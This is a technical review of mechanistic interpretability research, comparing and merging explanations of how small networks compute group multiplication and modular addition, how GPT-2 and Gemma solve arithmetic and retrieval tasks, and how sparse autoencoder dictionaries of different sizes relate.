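The network has one hidden layer, typically with $m = 128$ neurons. Neuron $i$ adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$ and applies ReLU to the sum. The weights $w_u^i$ turn that output into scores, and $w_b$ is a fixed bias. Three lists of 120 numbers thus describe a neuron completely, and the two accounts are different interpretations of those lists.

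Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, wrote the lists in terms of representations. In the network they studied most closely, 119 neurons used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation and 2 were always off. They concluded that the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(x \star y)$, and scores each $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(x \star y \star z^{-1})$. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer gets the highest score.

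Ablations supported this account. The component of neuron activity that matched $\rho(x \star y)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, but removing it raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard representation's matrices from the activations almost exactly.

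In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the same design and noticed that a neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects, and more than 99.2% of the neurons were concentrated on cosets to some degree. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

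One of their examples is a neuron that responds to which place $x$ moves to 1, and to where $y$ moves 5:

| Place $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from $x$ if $x(k) = 1$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from $y$ if $y(5) = k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when $k$ is the same for both. In that case $y$ moves 5 to $k$ and $x$ moves $k$ to 1, so $x \star y$ moves 5 to 1. If the neuron fires, the product cannot be any of the 24 permutations that move 5 to 1. The neuron outputs 0 both when the inputs cancel and when their sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons to tell those cases apart. There are 25 pairs of places like 5 and 1, and knowing for every pair whether the product moves the first place to the second identifies the product.

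Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s. They offered another explanation for why the scores resembled traces. In the standard representation, the trace of $\rho(x \star y \star z^{-1})$ is the number of positions that $x \star y$ and $z$ send to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts the cosets $x \star y$ and $z$ share would therefore produce similar scores without multiplying any matrices. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two accounts cannot be equivalent.

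The teams disagreed about the algorithm, but their observations about individual neurons were compatible, because a list of 120 numbers can come from one representation and also be constant on cosets.

### The merged account

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) asked which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors that the representation permutes, and they called these sets $\rho$-sets.

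The standard representation acts on lists of five numbers that sum to zero, which form a four-dimensional space. Let $b_k$ be the vector with 0.8 in place $k$ and −0.2 everywhere else. A permutation that moves $k$ to $j$ turns $b_k$ into $b_j$, so applying any of the 120 permutations only shuffles these five vectors among themselves. They form a $\rho$-set. In the merged account, each neuron has two vectors $b$ and $b'$ from such a set, and all the neurons in one circuit share a third vector $a$. Up to scale, the neuron's weights are

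$$w_l(x) = b^\top \rho(x)\, a, \qquad w_r(y) = -a^\top \rho(y)\, b', \qquad w_u(z) = -b^\top \rho(z)\, b'$$

The coset neuron in the table above fits this formula with $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$, $b = b_1$ and $b' = b_5$. If $y$ moves 5 to $k$, then $\rho(y)b_5 = b_k$, and $w_r(y)$ is minus the $k$-th entry of $a$. For $k = 1, \dots, 5$, that gives −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the bottom row of the table. The same steps for $w_l(x)$ give the row above it. The neuron takes one value on each of five cosets of 24 permutations because $\rho(y)b_5$ can only be one of five vectors. It also uses a single representation, because the formula contains only one.

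The formula also specifies the output weights, which the coset account only required to be lower on the relevant coset. Here $w_u(z)$ is −0.8 if $z$ moves 5 to 1 and 0.2 otherwise. When the neuron fires, it lowers the scores of the 24 ruled-out answers and slightly raises those of the other 96.

Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has the form $a^\top \rho(g)\, b$, with $b$ in a $\rho$-set, exactly when it has both of the older properties: it comes from one irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. The vector $b$ must also be unchanged by some permutation besides the identity, since otherwise the cosets would be single elements. Both properties follow directly from the formula. Conversely, a list that is constant on cosets is a sum of pieces, each from an irreducible part of the representation that permutes those cosets. If the list comes from a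 single irreducible representation, only one piece remains, and projecting the cosets onto the corresponding irreducible part gives the vectors of the $\rho$-set.

Neither property is enough alone. The trace of the standard representation comes from one representation, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on larger cosets. Suppose instead that a list has 1 for every permutation that moves 5 to 1 and 0 for the rest. It is constant on cosets but mixes two representations, the standard one and the one that gives 1 to every permutation. Subtracting the list's average, 0.2, removes the second representation and leaves 0.8 and −0.2, which are the output weights above with the sign reversed.

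### How the neurons fit together

So far the merger only combines two facts about single neurons. The new part of the account is how neurons work together. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the $\rho$-set $\mathcal{B}$ (or several neurons that together act as one), and its contribution to the score is

$$f_{\rho,\mathcal{B}}(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b, b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big]$$

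For the five vectors above this sum has 25 terms. With $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$ it simplifies to

$$8 - \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a_{w(k)} - a_k\big], \qquad w = x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$$

If $z$ is the right answer, $w$ is the identity, so every term in the sum is 0 and the score is 8. If $w$ swaps places 1 and 2, the sum is 2 and the score is 6. No wrong answer scores above 6, because every permutation except the identity moves some place to one with a higher entry in $a$, and the entries are 2 apart.

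The score depends on the inputs and the answer only through $w$. The right answer therefore outscores the runner-up by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, a symmetry that Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. Neither earlier account had established this. The representation account left the ReLU step unexplained, and the coset account left open which values the neurons should take on the cosets and how their outputs should combine.

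The merged account may also explain a puzzle in the older results. $S_5$ has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, the standard one and a version that also multiplies the matrix of every odd permutation by −1. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one more often, even though the other performs better for the same total weight size. The extra sign turns $b_k$ into $-b_j$ for odd permutations, so the smallest $\rho$-set has ten vectors instead of five, and a complete circuit needs $10^2 = 100$ neurons instead of $5^2 = 25$. The six-dimensional representation would need 400, and none of the 50 networks in the earlier experiment learned it.

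The number of neurons a representation needs cannot fully explain which representations the networks learn. One of the five-dimensional representations would need 144 neurons for a complete circuit, more than these networks have, but some of them learned it anyway. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that higher-dimensional representations were more common in very wide networks trained on $S_4$, the permutations of four objects. Random starting weights tend to have larger components in those representations, and training amplifies the difference. A limited supply of neurons may favour small $\rho$-sets in the narrower networks.

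He and colleagues also proved part of the merged account. They studied networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. The networks start with small outputs and are trained on every pair of group elements. For any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The neuron's coefficient matrices in that representation become rank one, as the formula $a^\top \rho(g)\, b$ requires. The theorem does not require $b$ to belong to a small set that the group permutes, so it supports the representation part of the merged account more than the coset part.

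### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues tested the merged account by measuring how much it helps to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They wrote a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A verifier could run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest, or always return 0%, which is quick but useless. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee an accuracy close to the true one in less time than checking every input. The method is known as compact proofs because a record of the verifier's run is a formal proof, and a faster run makes a shorter proof.

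The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

In the example above, the margin is 2. If the real network's scores could reduce it by at most 1.5, the right answer must still score highest. If they could reduce it by 2.5, the verifier can't prove that the network is right on that input, although it may well be. Because the margin is the same for all inputs, the second step needs only one run of the idealised network. The total work grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

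Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and brute force showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for all of them. The merged account gave a mean guarantee of 50.4%, in an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 for brute force. (The 0.75 seconds do not include finding the explanation. The team repeated that search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee.)

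About half the networks got guarantees near 100% and the other half got 0%, so the average is not typical of either group. When the team inspected the failures, many of the networks did not fit the merged account. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and these networks also had higher loss and larger weights. In others, some of the pairs $(b, b')$ were missing. For the 55% of networks with neither problem, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. This figure is somewhat favourable, because the team identified the problems by looking at networks with poor guarantees. But both problems are visible in the weights, and a verifier is supposed to expose them.

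The merged account is more precise than its parts but true of fewer networks. All 100 networks had both of the older properties, but only 55 fitted the full circuit. The fit was worse for the even permutations of five objects, where 78% of networks had one of the two problems, compared with 48% for $S_4$.

A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one does not refute it, because the explanation may just be incomplete or the proof clumsy. The coset account scored 0% even though its central observation held in every network. Its verifier had to assume the worst case for everything the account did not specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

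### Interventions that a wrong account also passes

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering their networks and checking that accuracy changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group. The coset account cannot be true of these networks, but the results went the same way:

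| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both sets of input weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

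The absolute value test had looked like especially good evidence because replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, and Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account did not predict this. The merged account explains the result with the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = (s + |s|)/2$. The $s/2$ terms cancel when we add up all the neurons in a circuit, leaving only the absolute values. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already right more confident.

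These interventions were too general to single out the coset account. An interchange intervention, as used in causal abstraction, would be more specific. It would paste in the value for a different coset and check that the answer moves to the coset the account predicts. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes a test along these lines for networks that track a running product over a sequence. The test exchanges learned components between runs and checks whether predictions about cosets carry over when both sequences continue in the same way.

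According to the same work, the two older accounts attribute different information to a network. A full matrix $\rho(g)$ determines $g$ up to elements that the representation maps to the identity, while a single vector $\rho(g)b$ determines only the coset that contains $g$. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the matrix distinguishes all 120 permutations, while the vector $\rho(g)b_5$ distinguishes only five cosets.

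### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over networks that add numbers modulo $n$. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two papers from 2023. In both accounts, the network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$, where the frequency $f$ is a whole number. A network usually has several such circles with different frequencies.

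Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed what became known as the clock account, in which the network adds the two angles to get the point at $\theta_a + \theta_b$. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with a different attention mechanism instead take the midpoint between the two points, which they called the pizza account. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half their sum. But 1 and 7, which also add to 8, are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the sum can't be recovered from it. A pizza network needs other frequencies for such cases.

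The networks turned out to be much more alike than the two accounts suggested. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer of both kinds respond to a simple sum of two waves:

$$N(a, b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, worked out what this implies for all the neurons with one frequency. If each neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both inputs, then

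$$N(a, b) = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neurons together carry only the two numbers in brackets, however many neurons there are. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If the two phases are independent, the neurons carry four numbers, the positions of both points. The possible values of the two numbers form a disc, and those of the four numbers form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a linear projection of the torus. Neither case gives the clock's single point at $\theta_a + \theta_b$.

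They then examined 703 trained networks of four designs. The clock and pizza designs had almost the same distribution of phases, with the two phases close to equal. In two networks that Zhong's team had published, one clock and one pizza, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, learned the torus.

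The clock account was still partly right. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both designs contain both patterns. Pizza neurons appear in the first layer, and terms that depend on the sum of the angles, as in the clock account, appear in later layers and in the output. The two accounts therefore describe different stages of one computation, and it was a mistake to assign them to different networks.

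McCracken and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that covers both accounts, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and the two cosets have one number in common. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the team defined approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. They propose that neurons respond to approximate cosets, and that combining several frequencies gives one answer a higher score than the others.

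They proved that a few frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $p$ whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2p)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus 100 times larger needs only eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically, except that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding tend to use all the available frequencies.

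This unification is looser than the one for $S_5$. Any neuron whose input is a single wave is positive on one stretch of the circle, and such a stretch is by definition an approximate coset. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the finding that neurons fit simple waves, which held across many networks. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 also favoured frequencies that divide 66, which is some evidence of a preference for exact cosets.

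McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups. Wu and colleagues regard modular addition as a distinct algorithm. For addition modulo 53, the smallest $\rho$-set is a ring of 53 points, so a complete circuit of the kind they found for $S_5$ would need $53^2 = 2{,}809$ neurons. Networks trained on modular addition instead approximate an integral around the circle, which takes a single sum over neurons rather than a sum over all pairs. Both positions fit the evidence, because McCracken and colleagues describe what the neurons respond to, while Wu and colleagues describe how the neurons' outputs combine.

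## GPT-2 small adding three numbers: different accounts for different inputs

A merged explanation can use different accounts for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and found that no informative account of its middle layers was accurate on all inputs. So they kept several accounts and worked out which inputs each one fitted.

The prompts have the form "X+Y+Z=", with each number between 1 and 10, so there are 1,000 possible inputs. The fine-tuned model answers all of them correctly.

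### Seven candidate accounts

Each candidate is a causal model with one intermediate variable, $P$, which holds part of the sum. The output mechanism then adds whatever is missing. If $P = X + Y$, for example, the output is $P + Z$. If an interchange intervention copies $P$ from a source run on 2+4+7 into a base run on 1+2+3, the seven candidates predict seven different answers:

| Model | What $P$ holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
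|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}^X$ | $X$ | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| $\mathcal{M}^Y$ | $Y$ | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 |
| $\mathcal{M}^Z$ | $Z$ | 1 + 2 + 7 = 10 |
| $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ | $X + Y$ | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| $\mathcal{M}^{XZ}$ | $X + Z$ | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| $\mathcal{M}^{YZ}$ | $Y + Z$ | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| $\mathcal{M}^{XYZ}$ | $X + Y + Z$ | 13 |

For each candidate and each of the 12 layers, Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a 256-dimensional subspace that behaves like $P$. They searched the residual stream at all six tokens together, which has 4,608 dimensions. Subspaces of 64 and 128 dimensions gave similar results.

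Up to layer 4, the three models that hold a single number have high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which suggests that the network has not started adding. By layer 11, only the full sum fits. The change between these layers is gradual, and $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ and $\mathcal{M}^Z$ fit better there than the other partial accounts, though neither is fully accurate. The network probably favours $X + Y$ because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so at $Y$ it can use $X$ but not $Z$.

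Pîslar and colleagues call $\mathcal{M}^{XYZ}$ the trivial model. It is perfectly accurate in every layer, but this shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry the inputs' effect on the answer.

The two best partial accounts could describe a single state, in which the network has added $X$ and $Y$ and still holds $Z$ separately. Each candidate has only one intermediate variable, so these experiments did not include the joint tests that could check this.

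An IIA of, say, 70% is hard to interpret. The account might be right about every swap among 84% of the inputs and wrong about all other swaps (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7). Or the failures could be scattered at random, in which case the largest group of inputs with no failures would probably have fewer than 30 of the 1,000. The account would be worth keeping for most inputs only in the first case.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already looked for the largest set of inputs on which an account holds perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid, because a single failed swap rules out a set. They allowed some failures and used more than one account.

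### Combining the models

A combined causal model starts with a partition of the inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, one for each of the models $\mathcal{M}^1, \dots, \mathcal{M}^k$. It contains the intermediate variables of all the models, but only one model's variables are active on any given input. If $V$ is a variable from model $j$, its mechanism in the combined model is

$$\mathcal{F}^*_V = \begin{cases} \mathcal{F}^j_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

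where $\varnothing$ is a null value. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical split by the size of the first number. If $X$ is at most 3, the network adds $X$ and $Y$ first. If $X$ is 4, 5 or 6, it adds $Y$ and $Z$ first. If $X$ is larger, the combined model uses the trivial account, which leaves the intermediate steps open.

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. If $\Delta_k$ is the trivial model's group and there are $N$ inputs in total,

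$$\text{Strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_k|}{N}$$

In the example, the trivial model gets 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 0.6. Increasing strength usually reduces faithfulness, which Pîslar and colleagues measure by IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ gets every input instead, the strength is 1 and the IIA is that of $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ on all inputs.

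Strength measures how many inputs are explained, regardless of how detailed the explanations are. An input explained by $\mathcal{M}^X$, which specifies only that the first number is still separate, counts as much as one explained by $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$. The faithfulness score also leaves out swaps between groups. If the base has $X = 2$ and the source has $X = 5$, the source run has no value for the variable $X + Y$, so there is nothing to swap. In the example, the two informative groups contain 60% of the inputs, but only 18% of all input pairs have both inputs in the same informative group.

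### Choosing the groups

To find a good split, Pîslar and colleagues built an evaluation graph for each candidate account, with the inputs as nodes. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the account correctly predicts the result of swapping in both directions, 0.5 if in only one, and 0 if in neither. The IIA of a group of inputs is the average weight over all pairs in it.

Suppose there are five inputs, A to E, and two accounts. Pairs missing from this table have weight 0 for both:

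| Pair | Weight for $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ | Weight for $\mathcal{M}^{YZ}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 |
| B–C | 1 | 0 |
| A–D | 0.5 | 0 |
| C–D | 0 | 1 |
| D–E | 0 | 1 |

The procedure is greedy. For each account, it ranks the inputs by how well connected they are and adds them to a group in that order as long as the group's IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold. It then assigns the largest group to the corresponding account and repeats with the remaining inputs.

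With a threshold of 1, $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ can cover A, B and C. Adding D would lower the average to 3.5/6, or 0.58. $\mathcal{M}^{YZ}$ can cover only two inputs, D and one of its neighbours, so the first round assigns A, B and C to $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$. The second round assigns D and E to $\mathcal{M}^{YZ}$. Together the accounts cover all five inputs, whereas $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ alone covers three and $\mathcal{M}^{YZ}$ alone covers two.

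With a threshold of 0.35, $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ covers all five inputs by itself, because its average over the ten pairs is exactly 0.35. A second account then adds no coverage. A greedy search can miss a larger group of inputs, so the coverage it reports is a lower bound on what the accounts could achieve.

### What the combinations achieved

For addition, Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 7, using the subspaces they had already found. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combined models covered more inputs than their parts. For example, $\mathcal{M}^{XY}$ covered more when paired with $\mathcal{M}^X$ or $\mathcal{M}^Y$, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, combining models did not increase coverage.

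In the second task, GPT-2 small evaluates Boolean expressions such as ¬(¬True ∧ False). Each expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or", with an optional negation on each value and another on the whole bracket, which makes 64 inputs. The task can be solved by evaluating the bracket and then applying the outer negation, or by first moving the outer negation inside using De Morgan's laws, which turn ¬(¬X ∧ Y) into X ∨ ¬Y. Each candidate account contains one quantity from one of these two methods.

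At layer 10, no single account covered more than half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. One account records whether the first value has its own negation. Pairing it with the account that holds the value after that negation raised coverage to 75%. Pairing it instead with an account from the De Morgan method, which holds the first value after both negations, raised coverage to 88%, or 56 of the 64 inputs. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every account covered all the inputs alone.

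These Boolean figures are less impressive than they look, because an inert subspace, one that has no effect on the output, could produce much of the coverage. One account records whether the first value has its own negation. On the 32 inputs where it does not, every swap replaces "no negation" with "no negation", so the account predicts that the answer stays the same, and an inert subspace passes every test. Those inputs are half of the total. Among the other 32, 16 share the same value after the negation, so a second inert subspace would bring the coverage to 75%. If each account gets one group, only the 88% result is higher than two inert subspaces could reach.

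The result at the lower threshold has the same weakness. For these three accounts, only about a quarter of all swaps should change the answer, so an inert subspace would have an IIA of about 75% on the full set of inputs. The addition results are much less vulnerable, because an inert subspace could cover only 10% of the inputs for any one informative account, such as the 100 inputs that share a first number.

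The 2021 work partly guarded against this problem by counting a set of inputs only if it included at least one swap that should change the output. A stricter test would score only such swaps.

### Predicting which account applies

Pîslar and colleagues fitted the groups to all the inputs, without holding any out, and did not describe what the inputs in each group have in common. Their split therefore shows which inputs each account worked on, but it gives no rule for assigning a new input to a group. This matters little with only 1,000 possible inputs, but nobody can list all the inputs of a general language model.

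*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also groups inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, but adds the missing step of training a classifier to predict the group of inputs it has not seen. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The experiment tested the account that the model finds the answer by the sentence's position in the list.

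Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The account held mainly when the question was about one of the first three sentences or the last one. A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new prompts on which the account had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to 98%. So features from one decomposition can determine when to trust an account written in another, in this case one based on swapping whole activation vectors.

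A readable split of the inputs can also reveal a variable missing from the account. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is a true-or-false comparison of two tokens. A subspace in layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. This interpretation worked within the group of inputs where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false, and on those inputs the answer is just $o_3$. They added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the account as a separate variable, and the same procedure then split that variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$. This gave them a single, more detailed account for all inputs instead of two accounts for different groups.

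But a group can be readable and predictable without being good evidence. Li and colleagues also looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that encodes the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% within two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. A classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. Within either group, though, swapping one city's language for another's should change nothing, so a subspace that has no effect on the output would also score highly. Li and colleagues concluded that the subspace does not represent language in general.

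Any search for groups should also have a random control. Rai and colleagues scored how much each edge of the network contributed to each answer, clustered prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each cluster. As a control, they compared these circuits with circuits from random groups of prompts.

In all seven pairs of task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, the clusters largely separated the two variants. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in only two of the seven. When a circuit transferred in at least one direction, however, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Clustering therefore found the sharpest differences between mechanisms but was unreliable for subtler ones.

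### Several mechanisms on one input

Sorting inputs into groups assumes that the network uses one mechanism for each input. Larger language models use parallel mechanisms on a single sum, and the middle layers of GPT-2 small may do the same. The subspace for $X + Y$ might control part of the answer while separate copies of $X$ and $Y$ control the rest. A swap could then move the answer only part of the way, which IIA counts as a failure.

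Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built on the combined models but let all the mechanisms act at once. They studied the same kind of task as in the Gemma experiment above and found three ways language models retrieve an answer. They copied the activation at the last token of a source prompt into the model's run on an original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. For example, the original prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the source prompt "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

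If the activation holds a position, the model should now answer "jam", from the second clause of the original. If it holds the name in the question, the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it holds a direct pointer to the source's answer, it should be "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

In lists of 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal spread over neighbouring clauses, and the other two mechanisms helped to pick out the right one. Their combined model therefore adds three terms to get a score for clause $i$:

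$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and each of the other terms adds a weight to a single clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted this combined model to Gemma 2 2B on 70% of the 8,000 combinations of the three clauses and kept 15% for the final test. They scored how closely the predicted answer probabilities matched Gemma's, with 1 meaning identical. The combined model averaged 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a model that always picks the clause at $i_P$ and 0.5 for one that gives every answer equal probability.

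This is a better test than those in the GPT-2 experiments because it uses held-out combinations and compares whole distributions instead of single answers. But the targets were averages over 150 interventions for each combination, so the score does not measure how well the model predicts outputs for individual prompts. The sum also leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

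The balance between the mechanisms also depends on prompt length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the clauses, the three mechanisms at first behaved much as before. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. Weights fitted to short prompts may therefore not suit long ones.

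## Feature dictionaries trained on the same layer that disagree

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer explain the same activation vectors, but their dictionaries often contain different features, even if the SAEs differ only in size or in their random starting weights. This is a problem for merging larger explanations, such as circuits, because researchers build them out of individual features. An explanation that refers to a feature found in only one dictionary has no obvious translation into the other.

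Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, leaves nothing out and contains no feature that breaks down into simpler ones. They found that small dictionaries miss some features and features in large dictionaries often break down into simpler ones.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

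Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 features to 98,304. All eight used about 35 to 44 features per token, but the larger ones reconstructed the activations more accurately.

A larger dictionary could be more accurate because it contains information that the smaller one lacks, or because it describes the same information more finely. To separate these possibilities, Leask and colleagues moved features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. They call this stitching, and it has four steps:

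1. For each feature in the larger dictionary, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary.
2. If that similarity is below 0.7, classify the feature as novel. Otherwise, classify it as a restatement of something the smaller dictionary already has.
3. Add the novel features to the smaller dictionary one at a time.
4. Link each restatement to every feature in the smaller dictionary with a similarity above 0.7. This produces groups of linked features. For each group, remove the smaller dictionary's features and insert the larger dictionary's.

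The last step has to be a swap because adding a feature that repeats information already in the reconstruction would count that information twice. If both dictionaries represent an activation as 5 units of a direction $u$, keeping both features gives a reconstruction of $10u$.

Leask and colleagues found the threshold by separately adding each feature of the 1,536-feature dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary. Features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4, so 0.7 is not a universal boundary between the same feature and a different one.

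Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, 657 were novel. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so the novel features account for roughly half of the difference. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

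Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure to move gradually from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. Adding novel features increased the number of active features per token, and swapping features usually reduced it. Both steps improved reconstruction on average, although many individual swaps made it worse.

The intermediate dictionaries show that features from two SAEs can be used together in one dictionary. But stitching ends with essentially the larger dictionary, so it is more useful for finding how two dictionaries differ than for producing a third that is better than both. Its results are also evaluated by reconstruction, which does not test whether the features have the same effects under intervention.

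### Features that combine other features

Researchers already knew that a broad feature in a small dictionary can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they call feature splitting. In 2023, for example, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. During stitching, Leask and colleagues also found some features in the larger dictionary that were each similar to several features in the smaller one, as if combining them.

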